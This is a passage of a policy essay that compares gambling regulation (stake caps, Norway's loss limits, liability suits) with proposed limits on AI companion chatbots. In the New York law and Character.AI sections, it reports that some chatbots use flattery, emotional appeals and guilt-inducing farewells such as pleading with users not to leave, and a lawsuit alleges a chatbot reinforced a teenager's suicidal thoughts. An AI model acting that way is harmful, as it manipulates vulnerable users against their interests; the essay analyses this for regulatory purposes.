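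The rule does not restrict the limits themselves. Massachusetts staff had also suggested researching "proportionate limits", under which a bookmaker could not raise any customer's limit by more than its largest cut to another customer's. If the normal maximum is 100 and the most restricted customer has a maximum of 1, no customer could have more than 199. If the bookmaker cut nobody below 50, no customer could have more than 150. Oddly, the bookmaker could therefore raise losers' limits further if it treated winners more harshly.

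Australian racing authorities have gone further by setting minimum bets that bookmakers must accept. According to Racing Post, customers must be able to bet enough to win a specified amount. If that amount were A$1,000, a customer could insist on betting A$200 at odds of 5 to 1. The bookmaker could still refuse a larger bet, which limits its exposure to any one skilled customer. SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* reports that France and Spain do not let bookmakers limit individual customers' stakes.

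FanDuel told the Massachusetts regulator that operators' revenue had "plummeted" where Australia and Spain tried such rules. The minutes record no supporting figures, and the company had an obvious interest in discouraging the idea. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the regulator, also warned it that bookmakers would react by making the product worse for casual bettors (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, 2025). He expected fewer kinds of bet, worse odds and fewer promotions, according to InGame's *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*.

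Some of those changes might help people at risk. Fewer promotions would remove one way bookmakers draw back customers who are trying to stop, though worse odds would make everyone lose faster. Any minimum-bet rule would also need an exception for customers who show signs of harm, since operators have to protect them. Operators might be tempted to use that exception against winners. Brianne Doura-Schawohl, the responsible gambling consultant, told the Massachusetts meeting she feared that some operators already cite responsible gambling to justify limiting winners.

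### Prediction markets as an outlet

Gouker's preferred solution was to let skilled bettors go somewhere else. On a betting exchange, customers bet against one another and the company typically takes a fee. Prediction markets such as Kalshi work similarly. Someone who thinks a team has a 60% chance of winning might pay 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, and the money comes from whoever took the other side. The company doesn't lose money when a customer wins, so it has much less reason to limit winners.

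The Massachusetts regulator cannot allow exchanges without a change in state law. One of its commissioners was also concerned that prediction markets, which operate under federal jurisdiction, are only lightly regulated. If bettors who are limited by licensed bookmakers move to prediction markets, they have been displaced, even though the new service suits them better.

An exchange is less helpful to people who lose. It earns more when people trade more, so it still benefits from someone who cannot stop. That person may even face tougher opponents, since skilled bettors can stake as much as others will accept. Prediction markets may therefore resolve winning bettors' complaint about limits without reducing harmful gambling.

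### How precisely companies profile their customers

Online bookmakers record how long each customer spends on the app, what they bet on, and how much they stake and lose, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025). They use such records to set individual limits, sometimes separately for each sport. An operator that does this cannot credibly claim to be technically unable to set a lower limit for a vulnerable customer. The chair of the Massachusetts regulator asked whether companies could use the same logic to protect people.

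Bookmakers may not be able to recognise harm as accurately as skill. Closing line value gives them an objective measure of a bettor's skill within days of each bet, but there is no equivalent measure of harm. Even with this measure, bookmakers make mistakes. BetMGM acknowledged that it could mistake a casual bettor for a professional, and Fanatics admitted errors in restricting accounts.

Wrongly restricting a customer to prevent harm also costs a bookmaker more than wrongly limiting one suspected of skill. If it limits a casual customer who stakes £10 a week, it loses very little. If it restricts a wealthy customer who loses £10,000 a month and can afford to, it gives up all of that income. Operators therefore have a reason to act on weak evidence of skill and to wait for strong evidence of harm. Fines could change that incentive, but better software would not.

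*New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction* (Pearson, 2026) describes draft rules from the state's regulator that would make bookmakers contact customers who pass set warning thresholds. The rules would also bar bookmakers from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. This ban would stop companies from using one kind of profiling to sell more bets, without anyone having to decide which customers are vulnerable.

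### Usage caps on AI products

Chatbot providers also restrict customers who cost them money. If a subscriber pays £20 a month and uses £60 worth of computing, the provider loses £40, much as a bookmaker loses to a skilled bettor. The provider can stop the loss by capping the subscriber's use. Both kinds of company set limits to protect their margins, and customers may reasonably ask for clear notice of those limits before they pay.

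Unlike a winning bettor, who outwits the bookmaker, a heavy chatbot user is just using a service they bought. The provider can set the same cap for everyone on the same plan, which requires measuring how much each account uses but not predicting how an individual will behave. An ordinary usage cap is therefore weak evidence that AI companies can profile people as bookmakers do.

A cap could also protect a user by accident, which a limit on a winning bettor is unlikely to do. Someone who talks to a companion all night might reach the cap and go to bed. But computing cost is a poor guide to harm. A programmer running several AI agents could use far more computing power in an hour than a lonely person exchanging short messages until dawn, so a cap designed to control costs could stop the programmer but not the lonely person.

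The parallel fails most clearly when the user can pay to continue. If a companion app stops in the middle of an intimate conversation and offers another hour for £5, the cap is a way to sell more time. The provider's interest is then more like that of a bookmaker raising a losing customer's maximum stake than one limiting a winner.

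## The view that limits should apply to every user

Bookmakers can set a different limit for each customer, but supporters of a public health approach want the same rules for everyone, just as a speed limit applies even to careful drivers. If a product feature causes harm, they want lawmakers to change or remove it for all customers. Nobody then has to work out which customers are vulnerable, and the decision no longer rests with a company that profits from them.

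Such limits are also easier to enforce. British operators decide for themselves what counts as a strong sign of harm, so an inspector has to review their judgement case by case. The inspector can check a maximum stake just by trying to place a larger bet. Limits that apply to every user can also cover marketing. A House of Lords committee called a comprehensive ban the most effective policy on gambling advertising (Tupikova, 2026, *Lords Committee Calls a Comprehensive Ban the Most Effective Gambling Ad Policy*).

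A limit on every user restricts people who would have come to no harm. Whether this is justified depends on how much they lose, and on whether the people at risk stay within the limit or move to a product without one.

### The public health case against companion apps

*Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that lawmakers should treat AI companions more like drugs. In the United States, a company spends about nine years getting a drug to market and seven years getting a medical device there, while a software company can release a product and wait to see what happens.

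Brookings describes three ways AI companions do harm. Some lack safeguards against encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting children. Many use flattery and declarations of love to keep people talking. Companions are also always available and never judge, so teenagers may prefer them to friends. Brookings would remove the addictive features and bar under-18s altogether, as the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, proposes. It favours the ban because removing flattery would not stop a companion from replacing a friend.

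The medical comparison supports less than Brookings claims. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are greater, so a regulator following their example would also consider any benefits of AI companions for isolated people. Brookings acknowledges that studies of the harms are only beginning to appear. This limited evidence is a reason to test companions before release, but it makes a permanent ban harder to justify.

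### How compulsory limits work

Until April 2019, customers in British betting shops could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, or £18,000 an hour, on a type of machine best known for roulette. The government then cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced the hourly maximum to £360. Online slots had no legal maximum stake until 9 April 2025, when Britain introduced a cap of £5 a spin. A £2 cap for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May.

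A stake cap slows losses but does not limit the total. If a slot machine keeps 5% of stakes, a customer who makes 600 spins an hour at £5 loses an average of £150 an hour. At £2 the average loss is £60 an hour, so someone who plays all night can still lose several hundred pounds.

Norway caps each person's total losses instead. Most legal gambling there is with Norsk Tipping, a state-owned monopoly that requires customers to identify themselves for almost every game. The company can therefore add up each person's losses across all its products. Nobody may lose more than 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month after subtracting winnings, or 2,000 kroner if they are aged 18 to 20 (*Concentration of gambling spending by product type*). Some games have lower limits. The company also reduced the maximum for people aged 20 to 24 in February 2025, according to Lottery Daily's *Norsk Tipping lowers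 loss limits for young players* (2025).

Customers must also set their own limit, and Gaming Intelligence reports that the average is 3,600 kroner a month. The compulsory maximum therefore does not affect most people's gambling, and mainly restricts those who would set their own limit very high or keep raising it. But it is too high to protect everyone, since a person who lost the maximum every month would lose 240,000 kroner in a year.

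Germany limits deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed online operators, which report to a central database. A customer who has deposited €600 with one bookmaker can deposit only €400 with all the others combined until the month ends. British deposit limits cover one operator at a time, so a customer who reaches the limit with one can deposit with another. Germany allows higher limits for customers who prove that they can afford them. Customers can also exceed the Dutch thresholds of €700 and €300 if they can afford to, so neither country has a ceiling that applies to everyone.

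Regulators can limit speed as well as money. From June 2027, new gaming machines in Britain may not have "turbo" or "slam-stop" features, which let players speed up a game or cut a spin short. The new machines will also need time and loss limits and a display of how much the player has won or lost overall (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). Existing machines are exempt, so the change will take years to reach most players.

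### What happened after Britain capped online slots

The Gambling Commission tracked the largest online operators before and after the caps. The table uses its *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) and *Market overview* (2026), and coverage of earlier releases by InterGame (*UKGC publishes new market impact data*), SoloAzar, and Focus Gaming News (*New UK data shows record online slots yield*). Each percentage is the change from the same quarter a year earlier. The Commission sometimes revises old figures, so the percentages do not exactly match the differences between rows.

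| Quarter | Slot sessions over an hour | Slots yield |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024, before the caps | 10.0 million (up 9%) | £680 million (up 16%) |
| October–December 2024, before the caps | 10.4 million (up 6%) | £709 million (up 15%) |
| July–September 2025 | 8.6 million (down 15%) | £747 million (up 9%) |
| October–December 2025 | 8.9 million (down 16%) | £788 million (up 10%) |
| January–March 2026 | 8.9 million (down 12%) | £773 million (up 12%) |

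Long sessions had been increasing and then fell sharply, but some operators changed how they measure a session during the same year, which may explain some of the fall. If someone plays for 40 minutes, takes a break and plays for another 30, that might count as one long session under one method and two short ones under another.

The other figures are consistent with this explanation. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the number of sessions rose by 18% while the average length fell from 17 minutes to 15. Multiplying sessions by average length in the monthly tables of the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026) gives about 2.9 billion minutes of play in the earlier quarter and 3.0 billion in the later one. The averages are rounded, so this does not prove an increase, but there is no sign that people spent less time on slots overall.

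Online slots players lost more money. The number of active slots accounts rose by about 6%, and the average monthly yield from each rose from roughly £51 to £54. Total online yield fell by 2% in the last quarter of 2025 only because yield from betting on real events was poor. Over the year to March 2026, online casino yield rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion, according to *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026).

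The caps may have worked despite this growth. Operators kept about 3p from the average spin in early 2026. If that was around 5% of the stake, the average stake was about 60p, far below either cap, so the caps never affected most spins. A few people who used to stake £20 a spin could be losing much less while millions of others lose slightly more. Slots yield also grew more slowly than before the caps, although one operator had inflated the earlier growth by reclassifying other products as slots.

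The effect of the caps can't be isolated from the totals, because other things changed too. Operators began checking more customers for serious debt in February 2025, and from October they had to prompt new customers to set deposit limits. In early 2026 they also contacted customers about safer gambling 32% more often than a year earlier, mostly with automated messages. There is also no similar group of British customers who played without the caps to compare the results with.

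A better answer may come soon from a National Centre for Social Research study that combines interviews and surveys with data from several operators (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*). Publication is planned by the end of 2026. Data on individual accounts could show whether the people who used to place the largest bets now lose less, which was the purpose of the caps.

A low maximum stake does not guarantee a low loss. Seven years after the maximum stake on betting-shop machines fell to £2, the machines still brought in £276 million in the first quarter of 2026, and players lost an average of £12.48 per session. The average for online slots was £3.82, though sessions in shops and online may not be comparable.

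### Norway's fall in problem gambling

Norway's record looks more impressive at first. A University of Bergen survey found about 55,000 people with gambling problems in 2019, and the next survey found about 23,000. The number at risk fell from 122,000 to 93,000. Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* adds that fewer people were using foreign sites, so gamblers had not simply moved to those sites.

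Loss limits alone cannot explain the drop in gambling harm. Norsk Tipping had capped losses on its online casino games since their launch in 2014, yet the 2019 survey found a 62% increase in the rate of problem gambling, according to SBC News' *Norway's monopoly brought into question as problem gambling rates increase* (2020). The company tightened its limits before the next survey. But in Focus Gaming News' *Survey shows notable drop in gambling harm in Norway*, Henrik Nordal, a senior official at the regulator, also credits banks that blocked payments to illegal sites, the end of those sites' television advertising, and a national register of people's debts.

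Each of these measures probably made the others more effective. A monopoly's loss limit restricts gamblers much more when they find it hard to pay other operators. Britain has dozens of licensed operators and no limit on losses across them, so copying Norway's maximum without Norway's registration system would achieve less.

### How well anyone can measure displacement

Operators often argue that strict limits push customers to illegal sites. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers in which very few said they had gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit, but the survey would have missed anyone who had left Norsk Tipping altogether. The paper also cites a review by Delfabbro and King, who thought compulsory limits might be the only effective kind but warned that higher-risk gamblers could move to less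 regulated sites.

In Norway, the estimated amount spent with foreign gambling companies rose from 1.3 billion kroner in 2024 to as much as 2 billion in 2025 (Vikan and Rangnes, 2026, *Kulturministeren om Curaçao-avsløringer*). The regulator says it cannot conclude that the market grew, because it used different sources each year. However, first-time calls to the national gambling helpline rose by more than 40%, and online casinos came up most often. The culture minister points out that spending on foreign sites was much higher a decade ago.

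Britain has no official estimate of how much people lose on illegal sites. In *Illegal online gambling* (2025), the Gambling Commission explains why. One method multiplies the time people spend on these sites by what licensed companies earn per minute. Suppose people spend 100 million minutes on illegal slots. At the 32p a minute that licensed slots earned in 2018–19, they would lose £32 million. At the March 2025 rate of 24p, they would lose £24 million. If a quarter of the time went on registering and browsing, they would lose £18 million at that same rate.

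Even this calculation assumes that people lose money as fast on illegal sites as on legal ones, and nobody knows whether they do. Betting is the most common activity among users of illegal sites in the regulator's survey, but the data contain no figure for losses per minute of betting. Another method compares visits to legal and illegal sites and scales up from the legal market's known yield, which requires similar guesses. Asking people directly is worse, because they remember their spending badly. When the Gambling Commission asked people to name an illegal site they had used, only 38% could, and many named a licensed company.

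The Gambling Commission is more confident about the trend. Livesley (2026), in *Illegal gambling*, found no sustained growth in the time people spent on illegal sites over the 21 months to February 2026, ten before the slot caps and eleven after. This is good evidence against a mass move to illegal sites, but weaker evidence about heavy gamblers, since a few thousand people making very large bets would hardly change the total time. Some visitors use VPNs, which hide where they are browsing from. The Commission adds 30% to account for them, but VPN use jumped in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to gambling, so that adjustment may now be too small.

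Sweden estimated that 86% of gambling money stayed with licensed companies in 2023, according to Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026). This measure is more relevant, but it provides little information about who spends the other 14%.

In research on British bank payments, 45% of people who made repeated payments to illegal sites scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, and 91% also used licensed operators, according to *UKGC Study* (2026). The people a cap should protect are therefore the most likely to have another account that it doesn't cover. SBC News (2025) lists the absence of stake limits among their reasons for using illegal sites, alongside better offers, cryptocurrency payments and weak identity checks. This doesn't show that caps sent them there, but it does mean that a cap needs payment blocking and action against illegal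 sites to work well.

### Belgium's loot box ban

Belgium has already applied gambling law to another digital product, the loot box, which is a video game purchase that gives the player a random reward. Belgian law counts a game as gambling if players stake something, can win or lose, and the outcome depends at least partly on chance. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes met this definition, so companies could not sell them without a gambling licence. Some large publishers removed them or withdrew games from the country.

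Leon Xiao tested whether other companies had complied with Belgium's ban in *Breaking Ban* (2023). He examined the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. Players could also get around some of the changes compliant companies had made. Xiao worried that the ban gave parents a false sense of security and rewarded companies that ignored it, because their law-abiding competitors had left. He advised other countries against a ban unless their regulators were willing to enforce it.

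His test shows that Belgium enforced the ban badly, but not that the ban was impossible to enforce. All 100 games were available through Apple's app store, so the regulator could have looked for violations as he did and pressed Apple to remove them. Companion apps also largely depend on app stores. Linky's game of drawing cards of varying rarity might count as a loot box if users pay for the currency it requires.

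### New York's ban on unsafe features for children

New York has gone further than its earlier companion law, which covers all ages but mainly requires reminders and a protocol for suicidal users. The governor signed the new law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18:

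- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they asked
- using personal or health information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier
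- deceiving children about the fact that it is a machine without feelings
- other features that simulate companionship or deceive children, which the attorney general can add by regulation
- promoting or assisting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- optimising engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety measures
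- sexually explicit material

The law covers most general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. A provider can offer the restricted features to adults only after checking their age, and it cannot just accept a user's claim to be over 18. Everyone therefore gets the children's version until they pass a check. The provider must offer at least one check that either doesn't require government identification or doesn't reveal the user's identity, and it must generally delete the information afterwards.

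Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up its profits or to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data.

New York does not limit how long a child can use a chatbot, and its ban on engagement optimisation applies only when engagement takes priority over safety measures. But its ban on emotional appeals covers one of the clearest examples of pressure to stay. Nomi would probably break the law if it told a child "Wait, please don't go!", as it told Rauh's team. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the bill's sponsor specifically described chatbots that feign sadness to make young users feel guilty about leaving.

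### What the New York law could cost children

A ban on chatbots remembering personal information could hurt a child who was never at risk much more than a £5 stake cap hurts someone who bets £1. Brinsa gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. An exception for urgent safety information would solve this, but the law's text contains none.

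Flattery is also harder to define than a gambling stake. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst there, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that the law's wording doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends. If a single message can count as a violation, which is also unclear, a provider whose chatbot sent 1,000 flattering messages might face penalties of up to $25 million. The provider would then have good reason to make the chatbot cold or block children.

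Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may restrict homework help and coding tools. Its members have an interest in saying so, but the law's broad definition makes the concern credible. California's new law requires providers to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour and to undergo independent audits. That is easier on a company whose chatbot makes an occasional mistake, but it leaves more of the judgement to the company.

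Applying limits to every user saves regulators from having to identify vulnerable users, but this makes enforcement easier only if the harmful feature is easy to identify. Daily login rewards and midnight notifications are easy to identify, but a rule against flattery would replace disputes about which users are at risk with disputes about which sentences break the rule.

### Whether free-speech law allows such limits

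Tech:NYC also says the law's vagueness raises concerns under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show in court that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm.

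New York's bans on opinions and flattery are restrictions on content, so the state may need better evidence of harm than researchers have yet produced. It would have an easier time defending a ban on messages that assist suicide. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

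Gambling caps largely avoid this problem because a maximum stake regulates a payment. So the AI measures that most resemble gambling rules would be the easiest to defend in the United States. A ban on selling random rewards, for example, applies whatever the chatbot says. It is less certain that a cap on session length could be defended, since it restricts how long an adult can read or talk, but it does not depend on the subject of the conversation.

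### Session caps and a ban on guilt-inducing farewells

A mild session cap could resemble the breaks that Norsk Tipping imposed on its online customers in Norway. After about an hour of continuous play, it stopped them from gambling for 90 seconds and showed them a countdown, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. A companion app could do the same, or end the session for the night. Users could not dismiss such a break, unlike the reminders in California's SB 243.

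A high cap on usage time would barely inconvenience most users, but it could cut someone off during a crisis. Lawmakers would need to let that conversation continue or require the provider to connect the person with human help. They would also have to forbid the sale of extra time, or providers could use the cap to make more money from the people it is meant to protect. A cap on one app would do little if users could switch to another.

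A ban on messages that make users feel guilty for leaving would be more precise. Some experiments have found that such messages prolong conversations, and users would lose very little without them. A companion could still say goodbye warmly, but it could not plead with the user to stay or accuse them of abandonment. New York effectively has such a ban for children. Extending it to adults would raise the free-speech question again, although a state could argue that a company's attempt to stop a customer from leaving is a sales tactic.

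### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union has a broader ban that also protects adults. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

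A regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to exploit anyone, because the effect is enough for the ban to apply. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a game that analyzes individual children's behavior and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A companion app that did this to children would be an obvious candidate for enforcement.

A lonely adult has less protection. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a specific social situation. Article 5 also prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the victim is, but the regulator must again show that they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A provider can quickly check whether its product meets a £2 cap, but to know whether it complies with Article 5, it has to predict how months of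 using its chatbot will affect people.

### Foreign apps and downloadable models

A user who dislikes the limits on one companion app can install another from abroad. New York's attorney general can sue companies outside the state, but may be unable to collect a penalty from a small foreign provider. Banks helped Norway's regulator, because an illegal casino cannot make money without taking payments. A free companion app funded by advertising needs no payment from the user, so regulators would have to rely more on app stores.

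Downloadable models are even harder to control. Once someone has copied a model to their own computer, no provider can check their age, end a session or remove a feature. Web traffic data might show the download, but not the conversations that followed. Any estimate of displacement from companion apps would therefore be even less reliable than Britain's estimates for gambling.

But someone who moves to an illegal casino is still dealing with a business that profits from their gambling and may pursue them with bonuses, whereas nobody earns more when a person talks for longer to a private model on their own laptop. The person using the private model could still become dependent, especially if its makers had trained it to be affectionate, but they would no longer get daily rewards or messages asking them to come back.

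## The view that courts should hold companies liable

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's new chatbot law, so parents cannot use it to claim compensation for harm to their child. Supporters of liability want people like them to be able to sue. Courts already exist, so this requires no new agency, and a successful claimant receives money. Lawsuits can also bring out evidence. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents during discovery, so a provider might have to disclose its own research on how its chatbot affects lonely users.

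Discovery helps only if the claim gets that far. A defendant can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge then decides whether the law would offer any remedy if the claimant's account were true. American gambling claims have often failed at this point, before the operator had to disclose much.

In negligence claims, gamblers have usually failed to establish that the operator owed them a duty of care. One who succeeded lost on causation.

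### Calvert and Kakavas

In 2006 Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, asked William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. The company agreed but did not bar him, and he lost about £2 million. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the High Court held that bookmakers have no general duty in negligence law to protect problem gamblers from themselves. But by promising to exclude Calvert, William Hill had taken on a narrower duty, which it broke.

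Calvert still recovered nothing. The judge found that if William Hill had kept its promise, he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers, only more slowly. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. This reasoning makes it hard to sue one company over a habit that the customer could have pursued elsewhere. GAMSTOP might change the result today, because someone on the shared register cannot simply move to another licensed website.

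Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million at Crown's Melbourne casino in 2005 and 2006. He sued Crown for unconscionable conduct rather than negligence. He argued that Crown had knowingly exploited his special disadvantage by luring him with private jet flights and rebates on his losses. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), Australia's High Court rejected the claim. It found that he could make rational choices about gambling, since he sometimes stayed away and negotiated the terms of his play.

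The court also required proof that the casino actually knew of his disadvantage, not just that a careful casino would have noticed it. Under this rule, a company that pays little attention to its customers is safer from liability than one that studies them, which is the opposite of what British licence conditions try to achieve.

### American rulings on a duty to gamblers

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected a similar negligence claim in *Antar v. BetMGM* (2025). Antar and his VIP host had exchanged more than 1,800 text messages in seven months. Applying New Jersey law, the court found no duty of care toward compulsive gamblers and noted that courts across the country had consistently refused to create one.

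In *Macek v. DraftKings*, six customers said the company had caused or worsened their addictions. Loevy & Loevy's *Notice of Appeal* (2026), filed by the customers' lawyers, includes the full ruling. Kenneth Macek told one VIP host that he had lost $15,000 in a day. When he told another host about further losses, the host replied that there was "lots of great sports action on this weekend!" Avi Setton said he asked DraftKings in July 2020 to close his account, started betting again the next month and lost about $350,000. In 2024 the company locked him out, citing his 2020 request.

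Judge Joseph Leeson dismissed the negligence claim in March 2026. No Pennsylvania court had recognised a duty to protect gamblers from addiction, and he thought a federal judge should not expand a state's law. He also reasoned that Pennsylvania's legislature and gambling regulator had imposed many obligations on operators, including staff training on problem gambling, and would have created this duty if they had wanted it. He worried that people might use such a duty against shops that sell too much to compulsive shoppers.

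The comparison with shops is weak when an employee knows about a customer's losses and keeps sending offers. The argument about regulation is stronger, but it oddly turns rules meant to protect gamblers into a reason to deny them compensation. A Pennsylvania law also protects operators from lawsuits by self-excluded customers whom they let gamble.

Setton's claim resembled Calvert's, but Judge Leeson found that Setton had only asked DraftKings to close his account and had not shown that the company undertook to do so. Leeson did accept that Setton had a claim to the $45,000 still in his account, and transferred that part of the case to a state court.

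The customers had also argued that VIP hosts were fiduciaries, people legally required to put someone else's interests first. Leeson replied that trust alone did not make the hosts fiduciaries, because they did not control their clients' decisions or place bets for them. The same test would make it hard for users to claim that a companion app owed them loyalty because they confided in it.

Loevy & Loevy appealed to the Third Circuit in April 2026. *Antar* was an unreported decision under another state's law, so it does not settle the appeal. The Third Circuit could ask Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to answer the question, as it did in a case about Amazon's liability for defective goods sold by other companies.

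### Suits over addictive design and misleading promotions

Some gamblers have brought product liability claims instead. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerously defective product even if it took reasonable care. The claimant may argue that the design is defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger that was not obvious.

Courts first have to treat the app as a product. Leeson predicted that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court would not do so, because the state's courts generally reserve the term for physical things. He rejected a comparison with electricity, which those courts do treat as a product. Yet in *Beyer v. DraftKings*, a federal judge in Illinois had decided in November 2025 that the company's interface was a product, and let the case continue.

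According to Kilpatrick's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims*, Judge Denise Cote dismissed both the product and deception claims in *De Leon v. DraftKings*. She ruled that New York law generally does not compensate people for mental illness or distress without physical injury or property damage. The claim that promotions were deceptive failed because the app disclosed the full terms, and she expected a reasonable customer to read them, even if they were behind a link.

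In 2024, a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss a suit alleging that DraftKings' offer of a $1,000 bonus was deceptive. To get the full amount, a new customer had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days. Deception claims avoid the argument over whether operators owe gamblers a duty of care, but they don't help someone who understood the offer and could not stop gambling.

*Sage v. DraftKings*, which two Pennsylvania men filed in March 2026, is a fuller test of addictive design. They blame microbets (wagers on events within a game, such as the next pitch), parlays and push notifications. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026) reports that both men had previously bet in person or through bookies without serious trouble. Proving this would help show that the apps made a difference. The men also sued in a state court, which has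 more freedom than Leeson did to develop Pennsylvania law.

In July the operators asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel and DraftKings seek dismissal of lawsuit*, they argue that they have no duty to protect customers from their own lawful bets, that a free app is not a product, and that the men sued too late. FanDuel also wants to move the dispute to arbitration, a private process that its customers agree to when they open an account. Arbitration can still lead to compensation, but it would prevent much of the public disclosure that supporters of litigation want.

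### Whether a problem gambler can consent to marketing

In Britain, a man known in court as RTM avoided the duty question by suing Sky Betting and Gaming under data protection law. Between 2017 and 2019, the company had placed tracking cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He said this had caused him to gamble and lose more. The company needed his consent for these activities, and he argued that his addiction had prevented him from giving it freely.

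The High Court agreed in January 2025. RTM had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but the judge considered his state of mind and found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to make his own choices. She ruled that his consent therefore fell below the legal standard and that the company's activities were unlawful.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in April 2026. The court's summary of the ruling, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), sets out an objective test. The company has to show that the customer signified agreement through an action, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the individual customer's vulnerability is irrelevant.

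If two customers tick the same clearly worded box, the company therefore has valid consent from both, even if one is an addict who cannot resist the offers. The High Court's approach would have protected the addict better, but no company could have known from the tick alone whether it had permission. Companies would have had to judge every visitor's mental state, which would itself have required intrusive profiling.

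The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court and asked the parties which issues the court should decide. RTM's claims of unfair processing remain open, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Data protection law requires companies to treat people fairly as well as obtain their consent, and one appeal judge suggested that marketing to someone might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that the person could not choose freely. This remark does not bind later courts, but it could matter a good deal for gambling because British operators have to monitor customers for signs of harm, and their records could show what they knew.

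### Privacy and consumer complaints about companion apps

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the AI companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had processed users' data without a proper legal basis, had explained its practices badly, and had lacked age checks when the authority blocked the app in February 2023. The fine shows that existing law can reach a foreign app, but Luka was not fined for making users emotionally dependent. A provider could correct all the failings the authority found and still design its companion to make it hard for users to leave.

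American campaigners have targeted dependence more directly. In January 2025 several groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, that Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. Such a complaint asks the agency to investigate but does not entitle users to compensation. In September 2025, as part of a study, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

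### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

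Lawsuits over companion chatbots typically combine claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A family might argue that the provider designed its chatbot to continue an intimate conversation with a child when it should have told the child where to get help, that the provider did not warn parents of this danger, and that a careful company would have tested for it.

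In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's design and warning claims proceed. She found that Garcia had plausibly argued that the chatbot was a product, but did not finally decide the point. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before any court ruled on whether the claims were correct. The court dismissed the case in October 2026. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial, but it sets no precedent for other courts and leaves the causes of the death unresolved.

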